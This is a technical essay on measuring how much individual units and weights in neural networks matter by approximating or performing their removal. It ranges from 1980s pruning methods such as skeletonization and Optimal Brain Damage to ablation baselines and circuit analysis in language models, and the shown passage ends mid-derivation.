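# Estimating the relevance of units and weights in neural networks by approximating their removal

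## Trained networks and the question of what each part is worth

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many simple processing elements, called units, along weighted connections. A training procedure sets the weights. Nobody decides beforehand what a particular unit will do, and after training it is usually unclear how much any one unit or weight matters. In the late 1980s, several researchers tried to quantify this as the removal effect, the change in the network's error when a given unit or weight is removed.

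The direct way to measure what each part of a trained network is worth is to remove each one in turn and test the network again. That looked too slow, so researchers estimated the effect of removal from derivatives instead. Mozer and Smolensky scored units with a first derivative in their 1988 conference paper, *Skeletonization*. A year later, Le Cun, Denker and Solla scored weights with second derivatives in *Optimal Brain Damage*. Both methods depend on how these networks work and how people trained them.

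### Units, weights and error

Most of the networks in question were layered and feedforward. Activity enters at a layer of input units, passes through one or more layers of hidden units and ends at a layer of output units, without loops. Each unit above the input layer first adds up what reaches it:

netⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ oᵢ + bⱼ

Here oᵢ is the activity of a sending unit i, wⱼᵢ is the weight from unit i to unit j, and bⱼ is a bias, which acts like a weight from a unit that is always on. The unit then passes this net input through a squashing function, which maps any number into a fixed range. The usual choice was the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−net)), an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A net input of 0 gives an activity of 0.5, a net input of 3 gives 0.95, and a net input of 6 gives 0.998. A unit on either flat end of the curve is saturated, meaning that more input hardly changes its activity.

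Training also needs a measure of how badly the network is doing. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, used half the squared difference between the target t and the actual output o, summed over all output units and all training patterns (a pattern is one input together with the output it ought to produce):

E = ½ Σ (t − o)²

*Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989), a review of the field, describes training geometrically. The space has one axis for every weight, and the error is the height of a surface above each point. Training moves downhill on that surface. Removing a weight means jumping to the point where that weight is zero, and estimating the effect means guessing the height there from measurements taken where training stopped.

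### All the slopes in one backward pass

Gradient descent requires the slope of the error with respect to every weight. Backpropagation, the method in the 1985 report, computes all these slopes together. Estimating them by changing each weight slightly and rerunning the network would take one rerun per weight.

A forward pass computes every unit's activity for one pattern. Each output unit then receives an error signal, its miss multiplied by the slope of its squashing function at that point:

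δⱼ = (tⱼ − oⱼ) f′(netⱼ)

A hidden unit has no target, so its error signal comes from the units k that it feeds, weighted by the connections to them:

δⱼ = f′(netⱼ) Σₖ δₖ wₖⱼ

The calculation therefore runs from the output layer back towards the input. When it finishes, the derivative of the error with respect to any weight wⱼᵢ is −δⱼoᵢ, the product of two numbers already computed. Rumelhart and colleagues point out that the backward pass has the same computational complexity as the forward pass, and Hinton says the two together take time proportional to the number of weights. Any measure of importance that is a first derivative of the error thus takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

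For the logistic function, the factor f′ equals o(1 − o), where o is the unit's activity. It peaks at 0.25 when o is 0.5 and drops to about 0.0025 when o is 0.9975, so very little error signal gets back through a saturated unit. A derivative near zero can therefore mean either that a part is useless or that a saturated unit sits between that part and the output.

### The error near the trained weights

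A slope describes the surface only close by. To predict what happens after a larger move one can use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function around a point from its derivatives there. Write u₁, u₂ and so on for the weights, and Δuᵢ for the change in weight i. Le Cun and colleagues expand the change in error as:

ΔE = Σᵢ gᵢ Δuᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢ Δuᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼ Δuᵢ Δuⱼ + higher-order terms

The gᵢ are the first derivatives ∂E/∂uᵢ, which together form the gradient. The hᵢⱼ are the second derivatives ∂²E/∂uᵢ∂uⱼ, which form a square matrix, the Hessian. Its diagonal entries hᵢᵢ give the curvature of the error along each weight's axis, and its off-diagonal entries show how changing one weight alters the slope along another. The gradient has one entry per weight, but the Hessian has one per pair of weights. The paper's digit-reading network had about 2,600 parameters, so its Hessian had 6.5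 million entries.

A network small enough to check by hand shows the terms at work. Take one output unit with two inputs, no bias and no squashing function, so that its output is just the weighted sum. There are two training patterns: inputs (1, 1) with target 3, and inputs (1, 0) with target 2. Weights of 2 and 1 would fit both exactly. Suppose training stops slightly early, at u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 0.8. The outputs are 2.8 and 2, and the error is ½ × 0.2² = 0.02. The gradient is −0.2 for each weight, since raising either one a little would lower the error. The Hessian has h₁₁ = 2, h₂₂ = 1 and h₁₂ = h₂₁ = 1. Setting weights to zero then gives:

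| Set to zero | Gradient term | Diagonal terms | Off-diagonal term | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₂ only | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| u₁ only | 0.40 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| both | 0.56 | 4.32 | 1.60 | 6.48 | 6.48 |

The predictions are exact because the squared error of a linear unit is a quadratic function of its weights, so there are no higher-order terms. The gradient alone would have given 0.40 for the effect of removing u₁, an eleventh of the true figure. If training had run to the end, the gradient would have been zero, and so would this estimate. The last row shows that removing both weights raises the error by 1.60 more than the sum of the increases from removing each one separately.

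The second-order expansion is no longer exact when a unit has a squashing function. For example, a single logistic unit with one input fixed at 1 and a weight of 2 outputs 0.881. If the target is also 0.881, the error and the gradient are zero and the second derivative is about 0.011, so the expansion predicts that removing the weight will raise the error by 0.022. Removing it actually lowers the output to 0.5 and raises the error to 0.073, more than three times the prediction.

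Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, a textbook on feedforward networks, raise the general objection that the expansion is reasonable for small changes, but deleting a weight may not be a small change. They add that practitioners often stop training once the outputs are within some tolerance, which leaves the gradient small but not zero. They consider this a minor problem because the gradient term can be kept. The size of the change is a harder problem, because measurements at the trained weights do not determine the shape of the error surface all the way to where the weight is zero.

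### Smaller networks, and networks people can read

One reason for scoring parts was to improve generalization, meaning performance on cases outside the training set. Le Cun and colleagues wrote that, with a fixed amount of training data, networks with too many weights generalize badly and networks with too few cannot represent the data accurately, so the best size is in between.

There were good reasons to start with a network that was too big. Rumelhart and colleagues report an experiment by Yves Chauvin on the exclusive-or problem, in which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Increasing the number of hidden units from two to thirty-two cut learning from about 245 presentations to about 120. Hinton adds that training rarely got stuck in a poor solution if the network had a few more units and connections than the task required. Mozer and Smolensky therefore planned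 to train networks quickly with spare units, then remove the units that turned out not to matter.

A network can be trimmed without scoring its parts. Other groups added a penalty to the error function so that unneeded weights would shrink toward zero during training. Mozer and Smolensky thought such a penalty was tricky to balance against the ordinary error, and in their experience the result was often a compromise that only partly satisfied each. They also wanted an explicit measure of which units were most important, which a penalty does not provide.

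Pruning a network does not guarantee better generalization, though, because, as Reed and Marks observe, it may only remove redundant parts and leave the network's overall response much the same.

The other motive was to understand how trained networks worked. Mozer and Smolensky complained that on opening up a network "all you can see is a big pile of goo". The very small networks of the period were an exception. Rumelhart and colleagues printed a solution to exclusive-or in which a single hidden unit comes on when neither input is on and turns the output off through a connection with a weight of −9.4. When both inputs are on, their direct connections to the output turn it off. A reader can follow the whole mechanism from the seven numbers on the diagram. NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained to pronounce English text, had 309 units and 18,629 connections by Hinton's count,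 and nobody could read it that way.

Mozer and Smolensky were willing to give up some accuracy for an explanation that used only a few rules. They suggested that one might prefer a simple network that is right on 95% of cases to a complex one that is right on all of them.

A score used for pruning only has to identify the least important parts correctly, and retraining can repair some mistakes. A score used to explain a network must also rank the most important parts correctly, and the sizes of the differences between scores probably need to be right too.

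### Why large weights are a poor guide

The cheapest score would be one that anybody could read off the network: a unit with large outgoing weights ought to matter more than a unit with small ones. Mozer and Smolensky give four reasons why it may not. (The numbers below are illustrations.)

- **Cancellation.** A unit may send strong signals along several connections whose effects offset each other. If it drives two units equally, and those two have weights of +3 and −3 to the output, their responses to it can cancel there.
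- **Saturated receivers.** Suppose a unit adds 3 to the net input of a logistic unit. If the receiver was at 0, its activity rises from 0.50 to 0.95. If it was already at 6, its activity rises by about 0.002.
- **Weak onward connections.** The receiving unit may respond strongly and still have only tiny weights to the layer above, so the effect dies out one step later.
- **Near-constant activity.** A unit whose activity is 0.9 on every pattern, with an outgoing weight of 5, always adds 4.5 to its receiver. Raising the receiver's bias by 4.5 does the same job without the unit.

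Three of these concern what happens to a signal after it leaves the unit. A constantly active unit is different because its signal does reach the output, and may be large, but carries no information about the input. Whether such a unit counts as important depends on whether the person removing it also adjusts the bias, so the definition of the removal effect must specify this.

In one experiment, a network with four inputs was trained on patterns in which input A matched the target perfectly and input C correlated with it at only 0.2, so the network needed only A to do the task perfectly. Averaged over 100 runs, the weight from A was 3.15 and the weight from C was 0.83, a ratio of less than four to one. Actually removing A raised the error by 5.36, while removing C raised it by 0.06. The weights reflected the correlations in the training set, including those the network did not need for the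 task.

However, Hinton describes weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero throughout training by an amount proportional to its size. A weight stays large only if the error gradient keeps counteracting this decay, so its final magnitude indicates how useful it is in reducing the error. This greatly weakens the objection from saturation, for example, because a weight into a saturated unit receives almost no gradient and therefore shrinks.

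Weight decay does not fully fix the method. If the decay also applies to biases, a constant unit and a bias will tend to split their constant contribution between them, so the unit keeps a sizeable weight. A weight's magnitude at the end of training also reflects the slope of the error at that point, which can differ greatly from the increase in error when the weight is set to zero, as the example with two weights showed.

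The same caution applies to single weights. Le Cun and colleagues accepted that deleting the smallest weights is a reasonable first strategy, other things being equal, but one of their main aims was to get beyond the assumption that a weight's magnitude measures its importance.

### The price of testing directly

Mozer and Smolensky wrote that the real question is how well the network performs with the unit and without it. They accepted this measure in principle, but it requires a lot of computation because every training pattern has to go through the network again for each unit removed. With n units and p patterns, that takes on the order of np presentations. The measure is also difficult to compute when the training set is not fixed or the experimenter does not know it, since there is then no definite set of patterns to run.

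Testing every weight by removing it takes more computation than testing every unit, because a network has many more weights. The digit network in *Optimal Brain Damage* had 2,578 free parameters and was trained on roughly 9,300 examples, so testing every parameter once would have taken about 24 million presentations. Le Cun and colleagues called this kind of direct evaluation "prohibitively laborious".

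Reed and Marks calculate how long it takes to test weights by removing them. One forward pass takes time proportional to the number of weights W, so testing each weight on M patterns takes time proportional to MW². A more cautious method deletes only the weight whose removal does the least harm, retests the rest, and repeats. This can take time proportional to MW³, in which case doubling the number of weights multiplies the time by eight.

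Testing parts by removing them was practical on toy problems. The network with inputs A to D had ten training patterns, so forty presentations were enough to test all four inputs, and Mozer and Smolensky reported the exact values. Networks of practical size needed far more presentations, especially for testing combinations of units. Reed and Marks mention the extreme case of two units whose effects cancel at the output, so removing either one does great damage but removing both does none. Tests of single units cannot reveal this. Testing every pair of NETtalk's 80 hidden units would take 3,160 runs through the training data.

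Backpropagation, by comparison, computes the first derivatives for every unit and weight with one forward and one backward pass per pattern. For the digit network, this takes 9,300 passes in each direction.

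## What it means to remove a part, and what the effect shows

Before anyone can check an estimate of the removal effect, the effect itself needs an exact definition. The general form is simple:

removal effect = E(network with the part replaced) − E(intact network)

Mozer and Smolensky's relevance, ρ, has this form for a unit. A positive value means that the removal does harm, and a negative value means that the network does better without the part. But the formula gives no number until the experimenter has made four choices:

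1. What to remove: a weight, a unit, an input variable or a larger block.
2. What to put in its place. The units further on still need some number from it, and this number is the baseline.
3. Which error to measure, and on which inputs.
4. Whether the rest of the network may adapt before the second measurement.

Removing a unit is equivalent to deleting all its outgoing weights. Deleting a single weight replaces the signal on that connection with zero, which implicitly makes zero the baseline. One could instead use the average signal as the baseline by deleting the weight and adding that average to the receiving unit's bias, which would usually do less damage.

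The error after a removal can be measured against the correct answers or against the intact network's outputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) measures the importance of parts against the intact network's outputs. By that measure, no removal can count as an improvement, because the intact network already matches its own outputs exactly. If the error is measured against the correct answers, a part that increases the error has a negative removal effect. The choice of inputs also matters, since a part that the network uses only for rare cases has a small effect on average but may have a large effect on those cases.

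The effect of removing a weight depends on whether the remaining weights can adapt. In the earlier example of a linear unit with two inputs, training stopped at u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 0.8. Setting u₂ to zero raises the error by 0.48 if u₁ stays fixed. If training continues, u₁ moves to 2.5, halfway between the two targets, and the error rises by 0.23. The first figure applies to this particular network, while the second shows how well a smaller network could do the same task.

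### Zero and the average

Suppose the constantly active unit from before has an activity of 0.9 and now an outgoing weight of 2. Setting the unit to zero lowers its receiver's net input by 1.8. If the receiver is a logistic unit with a net input of 1, its activity falls from 0.73 to 0.31, which may well ruin the network's output. Setting the unit to its average activity changes nothing, because that average is also 0.9. Setting a unit to zero therefore shows the effect of silencing it without adjusting anything else, while setting it to its average shows what the network loses when the unit stops varying with the input.

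Mozer and Smolensky chose zero as the output of a removed unit. They imagined a gate that multiplies a unit's output by 1 when the unit is present and by 0 when it is removed. Skeletonization estimates ρ from the derivative of the error with respect to this gate. Activities in their networks ran from −1 to 1, so zero was the midpoint of the range. In a network whose activities run from 0 to 1, zero is the bottom of the range and the strongest signal a unit can send that whatever it detects is absent.

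This difference is partly a matter of notation. A network of 0-to-1 units can be rewritten as a network of −1-to-1 units that computes the same function by replacing each activity o with 2o − 1, halving the outgoing weights, and raising each receiver's bias by the halved weight. The constant unit then has an activity of 0.8 and a weight of 1, and its receiver's bias is higher by 1. Setting the unit to zero now takes 0.8 from the receiver's input instead of 1.8. A zero baseline therefore gives the unit different removal effects in two networks that compute the same function, while the average baseline gives no shift in either.

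In pruning work from 1988 and 1991, Jocelyn Sietsma and Robert Dow removed constant units without the damage that a zero baseline would have done. In their method, the designer inspects a trained network of threshold units, which are either on or off, and decides what to remove. If a unit had the same output on every training pattern, they removed it and adjusted the thresholds of the units above to make up for its constant signal, which is equivalent to permanently replacing the unit's output with its average. If several units always responded alike, they merged those units into one and added up the outgoing weights.

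A further stage of the method removed units that were neither constant nor duplicates. For example, a layer of three on/off units might have to distinguish four training patterns. Two of the units can be enough, because they have four combinations of states, so the third can be removed. The layer above may then have to compute an exclusive-or of the remaining two, which a single layer of threshold units cannot do, so Sietsma and Dow allowed for adding a layer. In such a case the third unit carried no extra information, but it put existing information in a form that the next layer could use. A removal test with the rest of the network frozen would have shown the unit to be essential.

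On a demonstration problem, their procedure found small networks that solved the task and generalized well. Networks of the same size that started from random weights could not learn the task reliably. Whether a network could do without a unit therefore depended on whether it had first learned with that unit.

Moody and Utans, in *Principled Architecture Selection for Neural Networks*, a paper from the 1991 Neural Information Processing Systems conference, applied the average baseline to input variables. Their "sensitivity" of the network to an input is a removal effect in the sense used here:

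S = (training error with the input fixed at its average) − (training error with the input as it is)

Moody and Utans trained a network to predict the credit ratings that Standard & Poor's gave to the bonds of 196 firms. The network had ten financial ratios as inputs and three hidden units. They ranked the inputs by S and deleted them one at a time, starting with the least important. They decided where to stop by five-fold cross-validation, fitting the network on four fifths of the firms, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every fifth had been used for testing. The cross-validation error was lowest after they deleted two inputs.

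They combined this with pruning of single weights by Optimal Brain Damage, and the final network kept 27 of the original 37 weights. Training error rose slightly, from 1.320 to 1.356, but cross-validation error fell from 1.807 to 1.697. The improvement is probably slightly overstated, since the same cross-validation had guided the choice of what to remove, but the example shows that even the sign of a removal effect can depend on which cases one measures it on.

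### Baselines for language models

The same choice arises again with language models. These are transformers, which consist mainly of attention heads and MLP blocks. Attention heads copy information from one position in a text to another, and MLP blocks are small feedforward networks that process each position separately. Every head and block adds its output to a running sum that all later parts can use as input. Researchers commonly replace the output of one head or block and leave the rest of the model frozen.

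To remove a part, researchers replace its activation with zero, with its average, or with its activation on another input drawn at random, which is called resampling. For example, a unit might have an activity of 0.9 on three quarters of the inputs and 0.1 on the rest, with a weight of 2 to a linear output. Replacing its activity with the average, 0.7, changes the output by a mean square of 0.48. Zero gives 2.44, because it also removes the unit's average signal of 1.4, whose square is 1.96. Resampling gives 0.96, twice the figure for the average, because the random value adds as much variation as the original value did.

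For a linear output and a squared error, the average is the best constant replacement, but this is not true in general. A unit that outputs −1 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half has an average of 0, a value that later units never otherwise receive from it. They may respond to it in a way that fits neither case. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage, which they call deletion and spoofing. In deletion, the model loses information it needed about the current input. In spoofing, the replacement value makes later parts respond wrongly, either because it indicates a different input or because it conflicts with the information still coming from other parts. A measure of a part's importance should include only the damage from deletion.

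Optimal ablation replaces the activation with the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. The method finds this constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the average activation. No other baseline that ignores the current input can give a smaller effect, because any such baseline is either a constant or a random draw among constants. The expected loss of a random draw is an average of the losses of those constants, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them.

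Li and Janson compared the baselines on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The model has to supply the recipient's name. As a reference, they used a counterfactual baseline, which is the part's activation on the same sentence with different, randomly chosen names. They measured the effect of removing each attention head and MLP block.

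| Baseline | Rank correlation with the counterfactual effect | Optimal-ablation effect as a share of this effect (median part) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Resampled | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Average | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median part, using a better constant than zero avoids nearly nine tenths of the damage done by setting the part to zero. By these medians, replacing a part with its average does roughly half the damage of resampling it, about what the linear example would suggest. The baselines also rank the parts differently, and the ranking from zero differs most from that of the counterfactual reference. These differences in ranking matter for pruning as well as for explanation.

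Li and Janson attribute all of the excess over the optimal effect to spoofing, because the best constant carries no more information about the input than any other constant. One can object that searching for the best constant is itself a mild form of adaptation. In a layered network, replacing a unit with a constant a adds a times the outgoing weight to the bias of each unit it feeds, so the search in effect retunes those biases to compensate for the removal. Some retuning is appropriate for Li and Janson's stated question, which is how well the model could have done without the part. It is less appropriate for measuring what the part contributes to the model as it stands.

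The counterfactual baseline causes few clashes because the two sentences share most of their words, but for the same reason the replacement activation still carries information about the original sentence. Someone also has to devise suitable pairs of prompts for each task, and for many tasks there may be no good way to do this.

### From damage to function

Someone who finds a large removal effect usually wants to say more than that the effect is large. If the network can no longer pronounce vowels without a certain unit, it is tempting to conclude that the unit's function is to pronounce vowels. Written out in full, the inference goes like this:

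1. Replacing the part's activation made the network worse at a task.
2. The harm came from losing what the part supplied, rather than from the baseline.
3. The harm falls on this task in particular, rather than on everything the network does.
4. The task suffered because the part did some of its work, rather than because this task is the first to fail under any damage.
5. So the part performs the task, or a piece of it.

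A removal experiment can show by itself that a part has a function, if removing the part harms the network. People also infer that a part has no function when removing it does no harm, but this requires assuming that nothing else in the network can stand in for the missing part.

### Activations that never occur in normal use

If the baseline pushes the later layers into states they never reached in training, the harm may reveal little about the part. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for this problem in activation patching. They ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored one part's activation from a run on the intact prompt, and measured how far the model recovered the right answer. They corrupted prompts either by adding strong random noise to the model's internal representation of the key words or by swapping those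 words for similar ones, for example replacing "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum" in a sentence about where the landmark stands.

Adding noise and swapping words identified different parts of the network as important. Earlier work with noise had located the recall of facts in the early and middle MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda found the same peak, around layer 16, with noise, but it was barely noticeable with swapped words. Across several settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On the two-names task, with the probability of the right answer as the measure, swapping words identified one of the three heads known to copy the answer and neither of the two that detect a repeated name. Noise identified none of the copying heads and one of the detectors.

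A head in the first layer appeared to hurt performance under noise, although earlier researchers had shown that it helps by signalling that a name has occurred twice. Zhang and Nanda found that the head's normal attention pattern had largely disappeared under noise, which they offer as tentative evidence that noise breaks the model's usual mechanisms. They do not claim that all results with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping words gave a sharper peak than noise did.

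They recommend swapping words, because the spoiled prompt is then an ordinary prompt. This makes the second line of the inference safer, but it limits which parts the experiment can find. A part that detects that the question is about a location has much the same activation for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, so restoring it changes little, however much the model depends on it. A zero or average baseline might find this part. It is therefore sensible to try more than one baseline, and to doubt a part's measured importance if it depends on a single one.

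Relevant parts can also be missed because of how the effect is measured. When words in the input were swapped, measuring the probability of the right name revealed only one of two attention heads that work against that answer, while measuring the difference between the raw scores of the right and wrong names revealed both.

### Harm to one task and harm to every task

A part can be necessary for a task without performing it. A calculator cannot add without its power supply, but the power supply does not do the addition. Ruling out this possibility for a part of a network requires testing other tasks with the same part removed.

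In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed parts from five language models with two to four billion parameters. They tested six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the two-names task and school science questions. For each task they identified a "circuit", the set of parts responsible for the behaviour. To find it, they scored all parts on 1,000 examples with a gradient-based estimate of importance and kept those in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They then set the whole circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Since removing any large set of parts does some harm, they also removed random sets with the same number and kinds of parts for comparison. On most tasks, removing the circuit lowered accuracy more than removing a random set did. The main exception was Boolean logic.

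These circuits had met the usual standard. But when the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points with one way of scoring the parts and 5.4 points with another. It was small because the circuits overlapped. In one of the models, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task.

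Li and Subramani repeated the whole comparison with the average baseline and reached the same conclusions. So a better baseline does not fix the inference here, because its third line, the claim that removal harms one task in particular, still fails.

Circuits made of smaller parts were more specific to their tasks. When the parts were individual neurons, the units inside the MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered performance on that task by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's circuit. But few neurons scored highly across many examples of the same task. The neurons in a task's circuit typically made up only about 4% of the high-scoring neurons on any one example, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and blocks. The neurons whose removal damages addition and little else therefore don't fully explain how the model adds.

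Li and Subramani also give the strongest reply to their own result, which is that the tasks may really use the same machinery. A model that has learned one way of looking things up in a text may use it for many purposes, and then a circuit shared by several tasks would be a correct finding. On this view the third line is too strict, and the conclusion should name a general operation instead of a task. A removal experiment cannot identify that operation, though, so somebody has to examine what the part responds to and what it sends on.

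### Fragile tasks and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists faced this problem long before anyone trained networks of this kind. If a brain injury takes away one ability and spares another, the lost ability may have had its own mechanism, or it may simply have been the harder of the two. Their standard remedy is to look for a double dissociation, in which one patient loses ability A but keeps ability B, and another loses B but keeps A. A difference in difficulty cannot easily explain both cases.

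In *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, Bullinaria damaged a network that had learned to read English words aloud. The network resembled NETtalk, with 300 hidden units, and was trained on 2,998 one-syllable words. After training, it correctly pronounced all of them, including irregular ones such as "pint", and 98.8% of a set of invented words. It had only one route for reading, whereas some theorists assume one route for spelling rules and another for whole words. They cite as evidence that surface dyslexics have trouble with irregular words and phonological dyslexics have trouble with invented ones.

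Bullinaria tried six kinds of damage, including removing random connections, removing random hidden units and shrinking all the weights. Whenever the damage affected some kinds of words more than others, irregular words were lost first, as in surface dyslexia, and he never got anything like phonological dyslexia.

As its weights shrank, the network mispronounced "pint" before "tint". Shrinking the weights makes all hidden activities drift towards 0.5, which moves the internal representations of all the words in roughly the same direction. The words that started nearest the border with a wrong pronunciation cross it first. Rare irregular words start near that border because, during training, the regular words that resemble them pulled them towards the regular pronunciation. The network had no separate store of irregular words for the damage to hit, though someone who saw only the pattern of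 errors might have inferred one.

This is a clear counterexample to inferring a mechanism from a one-sided loss. It doesn't count against inferring one from a double dissociation, since the single-route network produced only one of the two disorders. But a small network can also produce a misleading double dissociation. Bullinaria reports an analysis from his 1995 work with Nick Chater that counted the patterns for which a single connection's contribution outweighed the sum of all contributions, so that deleting that connection would reverse the output. This was true of every pattern in the smallest networks that could do the task, and of none in networks with more than about 150 hidden units. In a minimal network, then, one deletion could destroy performance on one group of patterns and a second deletion could destroy it on another, which would look like a double dissociation even though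 nobody would describe the network as having two modules.

Li and Subramani's comparison across tasks has some of the strength of a double dissociation. A fragile task may lose accuracy whichever circuit is removed, and removing certain circuits may harm every task. If these two effects are additive, they cancel in the average over all tasks and circuits, so they cannot explain a gap of 27 to 29 points. They could still explain a single result, such as a large loss on one task when one circuit is removed.

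### Parts that matter and show no effect

A unit can have a function even if removing it alone has little effect. Bullinaria deliberately gave his reading network about ten times as many hidden units as it needed, so that it would degrade gradually, as a brain does. As a result, removing any single hidden unit or connection had very little effect, even though the 300 hidden units together formed the only path from letters to sounds.

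The effect of removing a part measures what that part adds when all the others are present. This is the right quantity for choosing which single unit to delete next, but not for dividing credit among parts or deciding whether to delete many units together. For example, when two weights are duplicates, removing either one can have little effect even though removing both does harm. Removing parts in groups helps if one can guess which groups to try.

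Restoring units as well as removing them can show whether either of two units is enough to produce the right answer or both are needed. If either is enough, removing one has no effect, but restoring one when both are missing brings the right answer back. If both are needed, removing either one stops the network from producing the right answer, and restoring only one when both are missing does not bring it back.

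A network can also compensate for a removed part when all its weights are frozen and it has no spare copy of that part. Suppose the right output is 1, unit A supplies 1, and a later unit B supplies whatever is still missing from the total. In the intact network, B therefore supplies 0. Removing A causes B to supply 1 instead, so the output stays at 1. Removing B doesn't change the output either, because B was contributing nothing. In language models, this kind of compensation within a single run is called self-repair.

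Self-repair makes a null result hard to interpret. When Li and Subramani removed the neurons they had selected for the two-names task, accuracy on that task did not change. Accuracy would be unchanged whether the scoring method had picked the wrong neurons, other neurons had carried the same information all along, or later parts of the network had compensated for the removal.

Removing A while holding the later parts at the values they had in the intact run can separate self-repair from the other explanations. In the example, B then stays inactive and the output drops from 1 to 0, which correctly shows that A contributed to the output. But the network would never produce this combination of activations by itself, so the objection about abnormal states applies again. If the goal is only a smaller network, the ordinary removal effect of zero is correct for A, because the network can do without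 it. The zero for B is also correct, but deleting both parts because each has an effect of zero would take the output from 1 to 0.

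## The first derivative as an estimate: skeletonization

Mozer and Smolensky trained a network, scored its units, removed the unit with the lowest score and trained again, repeating these steps until only a "skeleton" of the original was left. A unit's relevance, ρᵢ, is the error without the unit minus the error with it. The score approximates ρᵢ with little computation.

### From the gate to the estimate

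With a gate αᵢ on each sending unit i, the net input to a unit j in the next layer becomes:

netⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ αᵢ oᵢ + bⱼ

Since the gate is 1 for a unit that is present and 0 for one that is gone, ρᵢ is exactly the error at αᵢ = 0 minus the error at αᵢ = 1. The gate is useful because it can also take values in between, which makes the error a smooth function of αᵢ with a slope at every point. The slope at αᵢ = 1 is the limit, as γ approaches 1, of this ratio:

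[E(αᵢ = γ) − E(αᵢ = 1)] / (γ − 1)

Mozer and Smolensky assume that the ratio is about the same at γ = 0 as it is in the limit. At γ = 0 the top of the fraction is ρᵢ and the bottom is −1, so:

ρᵢ ≈ ρ̂ᵢ = −∂E/∂αᵢ, evaluated at αᵢ = 1

For example, if turning a unit down by 1% raises the error by 0.002, the estimated increase from turning it off is 100 times that, or 0.2. Segee and Carter (1991) call this a "gross approximation" in *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks*, but they found that it correlated well with true relevance.

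Backpropagation already supplies the ingredients. The error signal δⱼ of a unit j in the next layer equals −∂E/∂netⱼ, and the gate affects netⱼ only through the term wⱼᵢαᵢoᵢ. For one pattern, then:

ρ̂ᵢ = oᵢ Σⱼ δⱼ wⱼᵢ

Summing this over all patterns gives the unit's score. The gates stay at 1, so there is no need to build them into the network.

This score deals with some of the objections to judging a unit by its outgoing weights. If a unit's effects on the next layer cancel at the output, the terms in the sum cancel too. If a receiving unit has only tiny weights to the layer above, its δⱼ is tiny. A unit that is always on can still get a high score, because closing its gate also removes its constant signal. If a receiving unit is saturated, its small δⱼ correctly reflects that a small change in its input does almost nothing, but removing the whole input may take it out of saturation.

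*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) still uses the same gate, applying it to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and text into driving decisions. The method attaches a gate of 1 to every attention head and every channel inside the MLP blocks, and uses the derivative to estimate how much the loss on a set of driving clips would change if the gate were set to 0. It then removes the lowest-scoring units and leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

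### The area under a curve and its height at one end

How far ρ̂ is off depends on how the slope changes as the gate closes. Since the total change in a function is the integral of its slope, the exact relevance is:

ρᵢ = ∫₀¹ (−∂E/∂αᵢ) dαᵢ

If one plots −∂E/∂αᵢ against αᵢ, ρᵢ is the area under the curve between 0 and 1, and ρ̂ᵢ is the height of the curve at αᵢ = 1, where the unit is fully on. Using ρ̂ᵢ replaces the area under the curve with that of a rectangle of this height and width 1. The two areas are equal when the curve is flat. ρ̂ᵢ is too low when the curve falls towards the right and too high when it rises.

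Trimming only requires ranking the units correctly, and an estimate can do that even when its values are wrong. The estimate ranks two units correctly if the unit with the larger area under its curve also has the higher right-hand end. This always holds if one curve lies above the other everywhere, or if the curves are positive multiples of each other. It can fail when two curves cross. Integrated gradients, a method that researchers now use on language models, reduces the problem by averaging the slope at several points along the curve, but it needs a backward pass for each point.

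### Quadratic error and the nearly perfect network

With the usual squared error, the curves do cross in an ordinary situation. One example is a linear output unit with a target of 1 that gets all of its activity, a, from a single hidden unit. With the gate at α, the output is αa and the error is (1 − αa)², omitting the earlier factor of ½, which doesn't affect any comparison. Removing the hidden unit changes the error from (1 − a)² to 1. The derivative estimate of this change is 2a(1 − a).

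| Output activity a | True effect of removal | Derivative estimate | Estimate as a share of the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 18% |

The hidden unit that brings the output to 0.9 contributes the most to the network but gets the lowest score of the three. The line for a = 0.9 falls from 1.8 at α = 0 to 0.18 at α = 1, while the line for a = 0.5 falls only from 1.0 to 0.5. They cross at a gate setting of about α = 0.71. An estimate taken at a lower setting would have ranked these two units correctly.

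The estimate goes wrong because the slope of a squared error is proportional to the difference between the output and the target. When the output is almost on target, closing the gate slightly barely raises the error, even if closing it fully would raise it a lot. At a = 1, the estimate is zero but the true effect is 1. This is awkward for a method that estimates the relevance of units only after training the network to perform well.

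### Why first-order relevance vanishes at a minimum

The same problem affects whole networks, and it doesn't require that the network fit every pattern. Each outgoing weight of unit i appears in the network only as part of the product wⱼᵢαᵢoᵢ. For a single pattern, with the gates at 1:

∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = −δⱼ oᵢ

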